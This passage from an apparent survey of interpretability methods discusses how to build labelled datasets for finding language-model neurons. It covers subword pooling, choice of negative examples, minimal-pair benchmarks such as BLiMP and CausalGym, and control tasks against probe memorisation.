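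Labelling every piece of a word keeps the pieces' separate activations visible. However, a word with five pieces then counts five times, and a neuron that responds only on the last piece gets low recall. Gurnee and colleagues probably used this method for parts of speech and other grammatical features. They mapped labels to tokens by character position and then sampled tokens, which would normally give every piece the word's label, though they don't state this explicitly.

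They probed two-word expressions at the last token. For facts about people, they used only the surname tokens, because first names reveal properties such as gender. For parts of formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, they counted every token inside the brackets but not the brackets themselves.

### How much the choice matters

Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, compared nine ways of combining pieces in nine languages. They trained small classifiers on the sixth layer of multilingual BERT and of XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model. These are some of the accuracies for multilingual BERT, in percent:

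| Task | First piece | Last piece | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 |
| Czech adjective gender | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 |
| English verb form | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 |
| Arabic noun case | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| Korean part of speech | 84.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| English part of speech | 95.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 |

The choice matters most when a language marks grammar at the ends of words and the tokenizer often splits its words. The tokenizer split 67% of the Finnish words but only 14% of the English ones. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, so the first piece of a Finnish noun could carry information about the ending, but by the sixth layer it evidently carries little.

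The gap in accuracy between the first and last pieces was wider in lower layers. It was widest for Finnish case, where the last piece gave eight times the accuracy of the first. A study that used only first pieces might therefore conclude that lower layers lack information about case, when the information is on a different token.

Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three policies, particularly outside English. In their experiments, using the last piece worked best for most grammatical features, but they tested no language that relies heavily on prefixes. The choice of policy probably affects a single neuron more than it affected their classifiers, which used all 768 dimensions and could draw on others when one was diluted.

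### Contractions and documents

Some written words contain two grammatical words. Portuguese "da" combines the preposition "de" with the feminine article "a", and the treebank labels the two parts separately. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues copy the tags of both parts to "da". This keeps the word in the data, but each neuron has only one activation for both parts. If a neuron fires on "da", the researcher can't tell whether it responds to the preposition, the article or the combination.

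English contractions can cause a worse mismatch. A corpus usually splits "don't" into "do" and "n't", while a tokenizer may split it into "don" and "'t". The token "don" overlaps both corpus words, so neither word's label is right for it. The simplest solution is to exclude such tokens and report how many were excluded.

Another solution is to pass the corpus's words to the tokenizer one at a time, as Ács and colleagues did. This prevents tokens from crossing word boundaries, but it makes the model's input different from ordinary text. XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer puts a marker at the start of each word. In Japanese, which has no spaces between words, this marker became a separate token for 93% of the words, so the "first piece" of a word was usually only the marker.

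Treebanks usually store one sentence at a time, whereas language models train on longer texts. Gurnee and colleagues merged sentences from the same document before aligning the labels. This gave them 1,438 sequences of up to 512 tokens, with about 195 tokens of real text in each on average. (The paper's text names the Penn Treebank as the source, but its list of datasets names the English Web Treebank, which fits the labels better.)

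Merging sentences gives the model the earlier text, which it may need to work out what a pronoun refers to. This only helps if the sentences were consecutive in the original text. If the researcher joins sentences at random, an activation may reflect an unrelated topic from the previous sentence. The researcher also has to add the length of the preceding text to every label's character positions, or the labels will be assigned to the wrong tokens.

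### Pooling over spans

Some concepts belong to a stretch of text, such as a noun phrase, a comment in a computer program or a passage in French. If the neuron fires on every token of the span, the researcher can sample tokens from it at random. But the neuron may fire only on certain tokens, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which ones. The usual remedy is pooling, which reduces the activations $a_1, \dots, a_T$ of a span of $T$ tokens to a single number:

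$$a_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \qquad a_{\text{max}} = \max_{t} a_t$$

Gurnee and colleagues point out that their averaging makes a neuron for French look the same as one for French nouns or French verbs. For example, in a French passage of ten tokens, three of them nouns, one neuron might have an activation of 0.6 on every token, and another an activation of 2.0 on the nouns and zero elsewhere. Both have a mean of 0.6, and if both have zero activation on English text, both separate French from English perfectly.

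Maximum pooling gives the two neurons different values, 0.6 and 2.0, but it doesn't show why they differ. It also makes a neuron that fires on a single accented letter look as relevant as one that fires throughout. Long spans have more chances to contain a high activation, so the maximum tends to rise with length even when the concept is absent.

Pooling also mixes in whatever else the span contains. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over whole sequences to identify programming languages. They skipped the first 50 tokens of each file, which often contain licences and other standard text, but probe accuracy was still lowest on HTML and XML, which contain a lot of ordinary prose. They took all their samples of human languages from the European Parliament. The shared subject matter helps keep topic out of the comparison, but they warn that the probes may still have picked up features of style or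 topic.

It is therefore worth storing the activation of every token and pooling afterwards. Once researchers have found a neuron, they can check what share of the French tokens it fires on. A small set of French sentences with part-of-speech tags is enough to check whether it fires mostly on nouns.

How researchers represent a whole sentence often depends on the type of model. BERT puts a special token at the start of every input, and researchers commonly use its activations to represent the sentence. Left-to-right models such as GPT and Llama have no such token. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025), which compares models with brain recordings, uses the special token for BERT-type models and the mean over all tokens for left-to-right ones. This is practical, but a difference between the two groups of models could then come from how the activations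 were pooled.

### The SentEval tasks

The best-known sentence-level labels come from the ten probing tasks in SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence vectors (lists of numbers that each represent a whole sentence). *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced these tasks to compare vectors from different kinds of model. The sentences are 5 to 28 words long and come from a corpus of books, and an automatic parser supplied the grammatical labels. Each task has 100,000 training sentences, 10,000 validation sentences and 10,000 test sentences, split evenly among the classes.

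The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a baseline that averages one fixed vector per word and so ignores word order.

| Task | What to predict | Classes | Averaged word vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | Length of the sentence, in ranges | 6 | 66.6 |
| WC | Which of 1,000 chosen words it contains | 1,000 | 91.6 |
| TreeDepth | Depth of its grammatical tree | 8 | 37.1 |
| TopConst | Sequence of its main phrases | 20 | 68.1 |
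| BShift | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 2 | 50.8 |
| Tense | Tense of the main verb | 2 | 89.1 |
| SubjNum | Number of the main subject | 2 | 82.1 |
| ObjNum | Number of the main object | 2 | 79.8 |
| SOMO | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 2 | 54.2 |
| CoordInv | Whether two clauses have changed places | 2 | 54.8 |

The high score on Tense shows why these tasks suit sentence vectors better than single neurons. The label gives the tense of the main verb, but in 95.2% of the test sentences this is also the most common tense in the sentence. An average over all the words therefore predicts the label well without information about which verb is the main one. The corresponding figures for subject and object number are 75.9% and 78.7%. On Tense, a neuron that responds to any past-tense verb would therefore get nearly the same score as one that responds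 only to past-tense main verbs.

The dataset doesn't mark which word carries the label, so the researcher can't simply look up the activation at the main verb. Length and tree depth are properties of the whole sentence, so the tasks that test them have no such word. The labels also contain errors. When one of the authors checked 200 sentences per task, the parser's labels for Tense were right in 85% of them, so even a neuron that tracked tense perfectly would appear to make many mistakes.

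A researcher can still adapt the Tense task by re-parsing the sentences to find the main verb. The most useful sentences are the remaining 4.8%, about 480 in the test set. They include sentences like "She says he left and took the keys", where the main verb is in the present tense but most of the verbs are in the past. A neuron for main-clause tense and a neuron for past-tense verbs should behave differently on these sentences.

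### Words the model has not reached

Annotators read the whole sentence before they label a word, but in a left-to-right model, the activations at a word depend only on that word and the text before it. Most current chatbots are left-to-right models, while BERT uses the text on both sides.

In "The complex houses students", an annotator labels "complex" as a noun and "houses" as a verb, but the words "The complex houses" read like a noun phrase about complicated buildings. A plural-noun neuron that fires on "houses" is consistent with the text so far, but it is scored as a false positive, and a verb neuron that doesn't fire there is scored as a false negative. The activations at "houses" don't change when the model later processes "students".

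"Houses" is a verb in "The complex houses married and single soldiers" and a noun in "The complex houses need repairs". Both sentences begin with the same three words, so if each starts a new text, a left-to-right model has identical activations at "houses" in both. No neuron or probe can therefore label both correctly from the activations at that word. With BERT, they can, because its activations at "houses" also depend on the words that follow.

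In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a property of one word in a five-word sentence, such as whether the subject is animate, from the activations at each position. Accuracy was high at every position for BERT, but low at positions before that word for a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model.

The loss is smaller when the probe uses the activations at the labelled word itself. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) changed several left-to-right models so that every token could draw on the text on both sides, then trained them briefly to fill in masked words. With Llama 2 7B, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.6% on parts of speech and from 88.2% to 91.6% on chunks. Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the added context. Without that training, giving tokens access to later words lowered the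 scores, because the model had never learned to use them.

An average gain of one point on parts of speech could still hide large losses on ambiguous words like "houses", because most words in a corpus are not ambiguous. The effect of missing the rest of the sentence also depends on the concept. Feng and colleagues found that ordinary Llama models predicted human ratings of how concrete a word is about as well as BERT did, so missing that context seems to do little harm for a concept like this.

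One way around the problem is to probe at a later token. In the five-word sentences, the ordinary Llama model's accuracy stayed fairly steady after the word in question, so the information was still available at later tokens. But probing later changes which neurons the search finds. A neuron that fires on "students" because the previous word was a verb is not a verb neuron. The activations at "students" also reflect the properties of "students" itself.

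Another option is to give the model the sentence twice and use the activations from the second copy, where "houses" comes after the first "students". BehnamGhader and colleagues tested this method, called echo embeddings, on 56 datasets for sentence and document vectors. It raised Mistral 7B's average score from 42.5 to 50.3, but Llama 2 7B's score rose only from 44.5 to 45.4. A neuron may also respond to the repetition itself, so findings from the second copy need to be checked on ordinary text.

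Researchers who study how a model processes text word by word are partly studying how it handles the missing context. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examines sentences whose beginnings suggest the wrong analysis, and notes that most earlier work used models that don't process text incrementally. For such a study, the better label for "houses" would be the analysis that the first three words support, kept alongside the annotator's final label. If no such labels exist, the researcher can at least score words in sentences with ambiguous beginnings separately.

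### What the dataset has to record

Matching labels to tokens requires the exact text the annotators labelled, with the start and end position of every labelled word or span. Tokenizers can usually output the start and end positions of their tokens in the same text, so a program can match labels to tokens wherever their positions overlap. Requiring identical positions would fail because many tokenizers attach the space before a word to its first token. For a contraction such as "da", the dataset needs the position of the written form as well as the labels of its parts.

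Many corpora store sentences as lists of words. Joining these words with spaces produces "do n't" and a space before every full stop. The model then processes different tokens from those in normal text, and a neuron that responds to odd spacing may look like a neuron for negation. A dataset that stores words separately should record whether a space followed each one.

The dataset should also record which document each sentence came from and its position in that document. Without this information, researchers can still use shuffled sentences individually, but they can't restore the context that the annotators had.

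## Choosing the examples that lack the concept

Once every label has an activation, the researcher has to choose negative examples to compare with the positive ones. A probe picks up whatever separates the two groups. If all the past-tense verbs in a dataset come from novels and all the other verbs come from recipes, a neuron for fiction will score as well as a neuron for the past tense. The researcher could then mistake the fiction neuron for a past-tense neuron, even though every label is correct.

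### Politicians, people and politics

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a search for a neuron that responds to politicians. Suppose a model has one neuron for politicians, one for people in general, and one for anything political. All of them fire on a politician's name, so only the negative examples can tell them apart:

| Item | Politician neuron | Person neuron | Politics neuron |
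|---|---|---|---|
| A politician's name (positive) | fires | fires | fires |
| A random token, such as "table" | no | no | no |
| A singer's name | no | fires | no |
| "The Democratic Party" | no | no | fires |

If the negatives are random tokens, very few of them are names of other people, so the person neuron scores almost as well as the politician neuron. If the negatives are all names of people who aren't politicians, the person neuron scores poorly, but the politics neuron still gets a perfect score. The negatives therefore need to include both other people's names and political text that names nobody.

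Their own data on politicians contained only names of people from six occupations, and each occupation served in turn as the positive class. The data on athletes had the same design with five sports. No negative example mentioned a sport without naming an athlete, which probably explains why the neurons for particular kinds of athlete later turned out to respond to almost anything about the sport.

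Some datasets for features of LaTeX documents mix two kinds of negative examples. In the dataset for finding neurons that respond to numerators, half of the negatives are tokens from denominators and half are random tokens. A neuron that responds to fractions in general will wrongly fire on the denominator tokens, and one that also responds to unrelated text may wrongly fire on the random tokens.

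When a dataset mixes several kinds of negatives, the false-positive rate (the share of negatives on which the neuron fires) is worth reporting for each kind. If 40 of 4,000 negatives are names, a neuron that fires on every name and no other negatives has a false-positive rate of 1% overall but 100% on names.

### Staying within the word class

For labels that apply only to some words, Gurnee and colleagues took the negative examples from the same word class. For example, they compared past-tense verbs only with other verbs. For part-of-speech labels, which apply to every token, any other token could be a negative example.

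The restriction can change a result substantially. In the earlier example, a neuron fired on all 100 verbs, 30 of which were in the past tense, so its precision for the past tense among verbs was 30%. If those verbs come from a text with 900 other words, and the researcher samples 120 negatives from the whole text, about nine of the negatives will be verbs. The neuron then has 30 true positives and nine false positives, which gives a precision of 77% and an F1 of 0.87, so it looks like a decent past-tense neuron.

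A dataset that contains only verbs gives no evidence about how the neuron responds to other words. A neuron that fires on past-tense verbs, "yesterday", "ago" and dates would still get a perfect score. The score therefore supports only the claim that the neuron separates past-tense verbs from other verbs. An easy way to find out more is to record the neuron's activations on the remaining words and list how often it fires on each part of speech.

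If most of the negative examples for past tense are infinitives, a neuron that responds to all finite verbs (those with a tense, such as "walks" and "walked") will seem to be a past-tense neuron, because its only errors are on the few present-tense forms. Balancing the negatives across the other verb forms would show that it responds to the present tense as well.

### How common the concept is

Precision also depends on what share of the data is positive. If the share is $\pi$, the neuron's recall is $r$ and its false-positive rate is $f$, then

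$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to a neuron that fires on 95% of the positives and 5% of the negatives:

| Positives in the data | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.95 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 16% | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.04 |

In the grammatical datasets of Gurnee and colleagues, 20% of the examples are positive, but many concepts are far rarer in ordinary text. If a concept occurs on one token in a thousand, a million tokens contain 1,000 positives, and the neuron fires on 950 of them. It also fires on 49,950 of the other 999,000 tokens, which is about 53 false positives for every true positive. The neuron is the same in every row of the table, but its F1 score changes with the share of positives, so F1 scores from datasets with different shares aren't comparable.

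Gurnee and colleagues also computed the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure meant for unbalanced classes, and got much the same results. But they computed both measures on the same sample, in which 20% of the examples were positive, so the agreement doesn't solve this problem. For the neuron in the table, the coefficient would fall from 0.86 at 20% positives to 0.13 at 0.1%.

To keep a precision of 83% when one example in a thousand is positive, the neuron's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.02%, or one error in 5,000 negatives. A test set with 4,000 negatives would contain fewer than one error on average, so it couldn't distinguish this neuron from one that makes a tenth as many errors. Rare concepts therefore need a very large set of negatives, even when a few hundred positives are enough.

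Readers can work out precision for any share of positives from the reported recall and false-positive rate, but only if the negatives are a random sample of everything that lacks the concept. For example, a false-positive rate measured only on verbs is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary text, where most words aren't verbs.

### The paper-title neuron

Random negatives can also miss a second concept that the neuron responds to, if that concept is as rare as the first. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that responds to the titles of scientific papers and found one with an F1 above 0.95. When they counted all its activations, fewer than half were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

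Both figures can be true. Suppose, for example, that a million tokens include 1,000 from paper titles and 1,500 from section titles, and the neuron fires on exactly those 2,500. A dataset with the 1,000 paper-title tokens and 4,000 random negatives would contain about six section-title tokens. The neuron's precision on this dataset would be 1,000 out of 1,006, or 99.4%, although only 40% of its activations in the full text are on paper titles.

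A better label for this neuron would be something like "heading". The researchers could have learned this from the probing dataset if they had included section titles among the negatives, but they would have had to suspect beforehand that the neuron fires on titles. When researchers don't know what to suspect, the practical approach is to run the neuron on unselected text, look for items it fires on that don't fit the label, and add them as a new group of negatives. The final score should then come from text that wasn't used to find those items.

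### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair gives the tightest contrast because its positive and negative examples share almost everything. "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself" have the same topic, the same length and three words in common, so a neuron that responds to cats or to short sentences can't separate them.

*BLiMP* (2019) introduced the best-known collection, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (BLiMP). It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence of American English. Linguists wrote a template for each set, a program filled in the words, and crowd workers checked the labels. The sets fall into 12 groups, including agreement, ellipsis and the placement of words such as "any" that need a negative context.

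Some studies, including *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), count 13 groups. The extra group seems to be selection, which covers whether a verb's meaning fits the nouns around it. Other studies put selection under argument structure, so results by group may not be comparable between studies that use different groupings.

BLiMP was designed to test whether a model gives the acceptable sentence in each pair a higher probability than the unacceptable one. This requires no training, so BLiMP comes as a single test set, and researchers who want to train a probe on it have to split it into training and test sets themselves. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used it to find neurons in the broad sense. For each set of pairs, they recorded activations at the last token, took their absolute values, and kept the 1% of neurons whose values differed most clearly between acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

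When they did this separately on two halves of a set, the two lists of neurons overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the set. As a check, they took only the acceptable sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random. The overlap fell to about 1%, so the original lists weren't just neurons with unusually large activations.

But random labels also spread every word evenly over the two groups, so this check can't rule out neurons that respond to the changed word itself. Comparing two sets about determiners and nouns gives better evidence. One set changes the noun ("that store" and "that stores"), and the other changes the determiner ("that store" and "those store"). The neurons for the two sets overlapped by 86%, which would be surprising if they responded to particular words.

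### What BLiMP leaves out

BLiMP's sentences are short and uniform. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that they average under ten tokens and quotes the pair "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing sentences that vary little in structure and have implausible meanings. A thousand pairs from one template repeat one structure with different words from a fixed list, so they are much weaker evidence than a thousand unrelated sentences.

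The selection of topics is also narrow. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, points out that BLiMP concentrates on phenomena that fit easily into minimal pairs, and that its overall score weights very different cases equally. A neuron's result for "syntax" on BLiMP therefore applies only to the parts of syntax in which changing a word or two makes a sentence unacceptable.

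BLiMP labels whole sentences and doesn't mark the word that causes the error. In "Craig explored that grocery stores", changing either "that" or "stores" would fix the sentence, so neither word is clearly the wrong one. In a left-to-right model, signs of the error can appear only from the first word that differs from the acceptable sentence in the pair.

Activations can be recorded at the word that differs between the two versions or at the end of the sentence. At the differing word, a neuron may respond to the word itself rather than to the error. The last word is often the same in both versions, but a neuron that responds there may summarise the sentence and have little to do with detecting the error. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports probe accuracy at both positions, which is a sensible precaution.

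### Pairs with no error

For many linguistic concepts, BLiMP supplies the wrong contrast. "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself" differ in whether the agreement is correct. A neuron for plural nouns fires on "cats" in both sentences, so its score is zero. To find that neuron, the researcher needs a pair that differs in number, such as "the cat" and "the cats", with no error in either.

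Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built pairs of this kind from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of grammatical tests. SyntaxGym presents its examples in groups. A group on subject-verb agreement contains four sentences:

- The author near the senators is good.
- The author near the senators are good. (ungrammatical)
- The authors near the senator is good. (ungrammatical)
- The authors near the senator are good.

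Unlike a single pair, this design uses each of "is" and "are" in one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, so a neuron that responds to the word "are" will not be mistaken for one that detects errors.

Arora and colleagues kept only the grammatical sentences, cut each one off before the verb, and gave both sentences in each pair the same distracting noun. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" should continue with "are". Each pair comes with the expected next word and the word that differs, so a researcher can test whether a candidate neuron affects the model's choice of verb.

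Most SyntaxGym tests have fewer than 50 groups, too few to train a probe. To get more, Arora and colleagues treated each part of the sentence as a slot. They removed options that would produce doubtful sentences, then combined subjects, distracting nouns and verbs from different groups. They dropped two of the 33 original tests that couldn't supply grammatical pairs, merged six about reflexive pronouns into three, and added one on gender, making 29 tasks. They used 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs per task in their experiments.

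They used these pairs to compare ways of finding a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, in Pythia models. They copied each direction's value from one sentence of a pair into the other, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the first sentence's continuation. In the largest model, the direction from a linear probe scored 3.42, the difference of means 2.91, and a random direction 0.01, where 0 means no effect. So with pairs like these, even a very simple method finds directions that affect the model's output. The study didn't test individual neurons.

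One of their case studies also shows why measuring activation only at the changed word may not be enough. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence starting with "The athlete" can't. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the information about the negation had its strongest effect first at "that", then at "has" in the middle layers, and at "landed" in later ones. A search limited to "No" and "The" would mostly find neurons that recognise those two words.

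CausalGym covers only English and only features with two values. Its sentences come from a few dozen original groups per task, so the training and test pairs can share most of their words.

### Errors and unexpected words

Ungrammatical sentences usually contain a word to which the model assigns a low probability, so it's hard to tell a neuron for grammatical errors from a neuron for unlikely words. BLiMP can't distinguish them because in most of its pairs the ungrammatical sentence is also the one with the unlikely word. A dataset also needs negatives that are grammatical but contain an unlikely word, such as "The actor won the battle" paired with "The actor won the award".

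*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* uses pairs like these as a test. It builds its training data by damaging 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg's books. Each sentence was damaged by either inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged a sample, it accepted about 94% of the original sentences and 6% of the damaged ones.

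The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the last token and tested them on data that people had written or checked. One of these test sets was CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which has 10,657 single sentences from the linguistics literature. About 70% of them are grammatical, which makes accuracy a poor guide. The study therefore reports the AUC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, with 0.5 as pure guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% confidence intervals were:

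| Test | Probe | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, compared within pairs (accuracy) | 0.84–0.85 | 0.78 |
| BLiMP, all sentences mixed (AUC) | 0.76 | 0.60–0.61 |
| CoLA (AUC) | 0.81–0.82 | 0.68–0.70 |
| SyntaxGym (AUC) | 0.61–0.66 | 0.51–0.55 |

The first two rows use the same sentences and the same probe. Within a pair, any effect of topic or length cancels out, and the probe only has to rank one sentence above the other. Mixing the sentences brings those effects back, and the score drops. A neuron can therefore score well on minimal pairs even if no single threshold separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in general.

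The probe did better than the model's own sentence probabilities on grammar, but substantially worse on the pairs that differed only in plausibility. Its scores also correlated only moderately with those probabilities (0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, depending on the model). So the probe separates grammaticality from plausibility to a useful degree. Doing worse than sentence probability doesn't show that the probe ignores plausibility completely, since such a probe would score at chance on the plausibility pairs.

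These findings, including the plausibility comparison, come from a probe that uses a whole layer. The neurons the study selected had their largest advantage over random ones in the smallest set, which had about ten neurons. The plausibility comparison didn't test this small set separately, so it remains open whether its neurons respond to errors or to odd sentences in general.

The type of damage also affected what the probe learned. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe trained on damaged sentences ranked 98% of BLiMP's determiner-noun pairs correctly, but only 78% of the ellipsis pairs, compared with 86% of the ellipsis pairs for sentence probability. Perhaps random insertions and shuffles resemble some errors more than others. Probes trained on BLiMP recognised the damaged sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. This suggests that crude negatives make an easy test, and that a high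 score on them is weak evidence that a probe can detect subtle errors.

### A search for error detectors

In a second study from 2026, *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó asked whether models have components that respond specifically to errors. They examined sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons, in four layers of each of six models, from GPT-2 small to a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

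They ranked the features by how much more active they were on BLiMP's unacceptable sentences than on the acceptable ones. Then they switched off the top features and compared the effect with switching off the same number of random features. A set of error detectors should pass three tests:

1. Switching it off makes unacceptable sentences more probable.
2. The probability of acceptable sentences hardly changes.
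3. Unacceptable sentences gain more than acceptable ones.

The first test succeeded with statistical significance in 59 of the 78 combinations of 13 phenomenon groups and six models, but all three tests succeeded together in only one, in GPT-2. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, switching off the features raised the log-probability of unacceptable sentences by 0.26 and of acceptable ones by 0.23. These features seem to respond to something that acceptable and unacceptable sentences share, which Hardy and Padó suggest is general fluency. They also found no single feature that worked for all the phenomena.

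The third test is stricter than its description. The published formula compares the two sentences' probabilities after the features are turned off, but doesn't subtract the earlier difference between them. Determiner-noun agreement in GPT-2 fails the test, although the unacceptable sentences gained 0.19 and the acceptable ones only 0.05. Some of the failures on this test may be due to the formula. The second test doesn't have this problem, so its failures are better evidence against dedicated error detectors.

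The two studies are compatible. A probe can predict grammaticality from a weighted sum of many activations even if no component responds to errors alone. Hardy and Padó's result for autoencoder features also doesn't rule out an error neuron, because they didn't test neurons, and they mention that the autoencoders may have failed to isolate the relevant features. But anyone who finds a candidate error neuron with BLiMP should expect it to respond to acceptable sentences too, and should check it on pairs that differ only in plausibility.

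### Keeping the structure and changing the words

Grammar and meaning are also linked in ordinary text. Subjects are often people, and phrases after "in" are often places, so a probe for grammatical structure can succeed partly by recognising what the words mean. It is hard to find negative examples that break every such link, but an alternative is to change the words in both the positive and negative examples and keep the labels the same.

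In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) replaced a third or two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with words that occur elsewhere in the corpus with the same part of speech, the same relation to the word they depend on, and the same kinds of dependents. With two thirds of the words replaced, a sentence that began "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board" became "Mesnil Vitulli, 9.76 beers state-owned, ca succeed either board", which is meaningless but keeps most of the original structure.

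They trained and tested linear probes on each version of the text. These are the accuracies for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT:

| Task | Original text | One third replaced | Two thirds replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a word in its phrase | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.3% |
| Position and type of phrase | 91.2% | 89.2% | 87.1% |
| Smallest phrase containing two given words | 82.8% | 79.7% | 77.4% |

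The small losses suggest that the probes relied mainly on structure. These losses may overstate the role of meaning, because the replacement sometimes also damages the grammar. For example, one altered sentence contains "did rejected", so a probe could lose accuracy there even if it used no information about meaning.

The results for neurons are harder to interpret. Arps and colleagues ranked the neurons for the first task on each version of the text and compared the top 1%. They found that only 16% of these neurons were the same for the original text and the version with two thirds replaced, and concluded that different neurons capture syntax and meaning.

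A further comparison in their appendix makes this doubtful. If altered text directed the probe towards syntax neurons, the two altered versions should share clearly more top neurons with each other than either shares with the original. They shared only 15% of their top neurons with each other. In the top 10%, they shared 27%, against 25% and 21% with the original, which is a small difference at best.

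Unstable rankings could explain most of the disagreement. Here too, randomly chosen neurons did nearly as well as the top-ranked ones, so a small change in the data can change which neurons rank highest. Ranking the neurons twice, on different halves of the original text, would show how much overlap to expect when the meaning is intact.

Altered text also requires a lot of data. Arps and colleagues found that the gap between original and altered text shrank as the training set grew from 10,000 to 38,000 sentences. A study with a small treebank could therefore overestimate how much a probe depends on meaning.

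### Natural or constructed examples

Natural text contains negatives that no researcher would think of, at their real frequencies. Only tests on natural text revealed that the paper-title neuron also responds to section titles. But natural text also preserves every correlation between the concept and the features that usually occur with it, so a neuron that detects one of those features can be mistaken for one that detects the concept. Constructed pairs break these correlations, but only the ones their designer had in mind.

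One can combine the two by making small changes to real sentences. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian counterpart to BLiMP, has 45 sets of 1,000 pairs. It takes sentences from several kinds of text, parses them automatically, and introduces one error in each using rules written by experts. It excludes pairs whose original sentence appeared to be in the training data of any of 25 language models. Twenty native speakers with training in linguistics then confirmed that the pairs isolate the intended phenomenon. This method gives more varied sentences than templates do, but it needs a good parser and a separate rule for each phenomenon.

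Some evidence suggests that neurons found with constructed pairs also matter for other datasets. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found significant overlap between the neurons they located with BLiMP and with other collections, which differ in sentence length and construction method. However, the "social security" neurons passed a carefully chosen contrast and still fired on unrelated phrases, so a tight contrast can rule out specific alternatives but can't show that a neuron responds to only one concept.

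It is therefore better to start the search with natural text and then use constructed pairs to choose among the candidates. For the past tense, a researcher could rank neurons on the verbs of a treebank and test the best twenty on pairs such as "She walks home" and "She walked home". For the neurons that pass, the researcher should then record activations on unselected text, count how many fall on past-tense verbs, and read a sample of the rest.

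## Preventing memorised words and chance matches

Even with well-chosen negative examples, a probe can score well without finding anything general. It may have learned the labels of individual words, or the search may have found a neuron that matches the labels by chance. Both risks depend on which words the dataset contains and how often it repeats them.

### How a probe learns words

In a treebank, "the" is almost always a determiner. The activations it produces vary from sentence to sentence, but a few hundred neurons together are usually enough to identify the word. A probe can therefore learn to label activations like those for "the" as determiners and activations like those for "of" as prepositions. Testing on held-out text doesn't reveal this, because it contains the same common words.

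Memorising words harms a neuron search mainly by distorting the ranking. If the probe uses its weights to recognise "the", the neurons that identify this word rank highest for determiners, even if they don't respond to "a" or "these".

### The control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. For English parts of speech, it has five steps:

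1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, using the real tags' frequencies as probabilities.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in both the training and the test text. If "the" draws the tag for adverbs, it is an adverb everywhere.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

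The result is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to recognise each word and recall its tag. It can only guess for words that didn't occur in training. Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018 (accuracy in percent):

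| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, activations first reduced to 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags and over 21 points higher on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may well come from memorising. It also often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, apparently because of the final "s". The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

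Control tasks remain common. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use selectivity instead of raw accuracy to track when Pythia models acquire linguistic concepts. For concepts that belong to sequences of two or three tokens, they draw a random value for each distinct sequence, which is sensible because a probe could memorise whole sequences.

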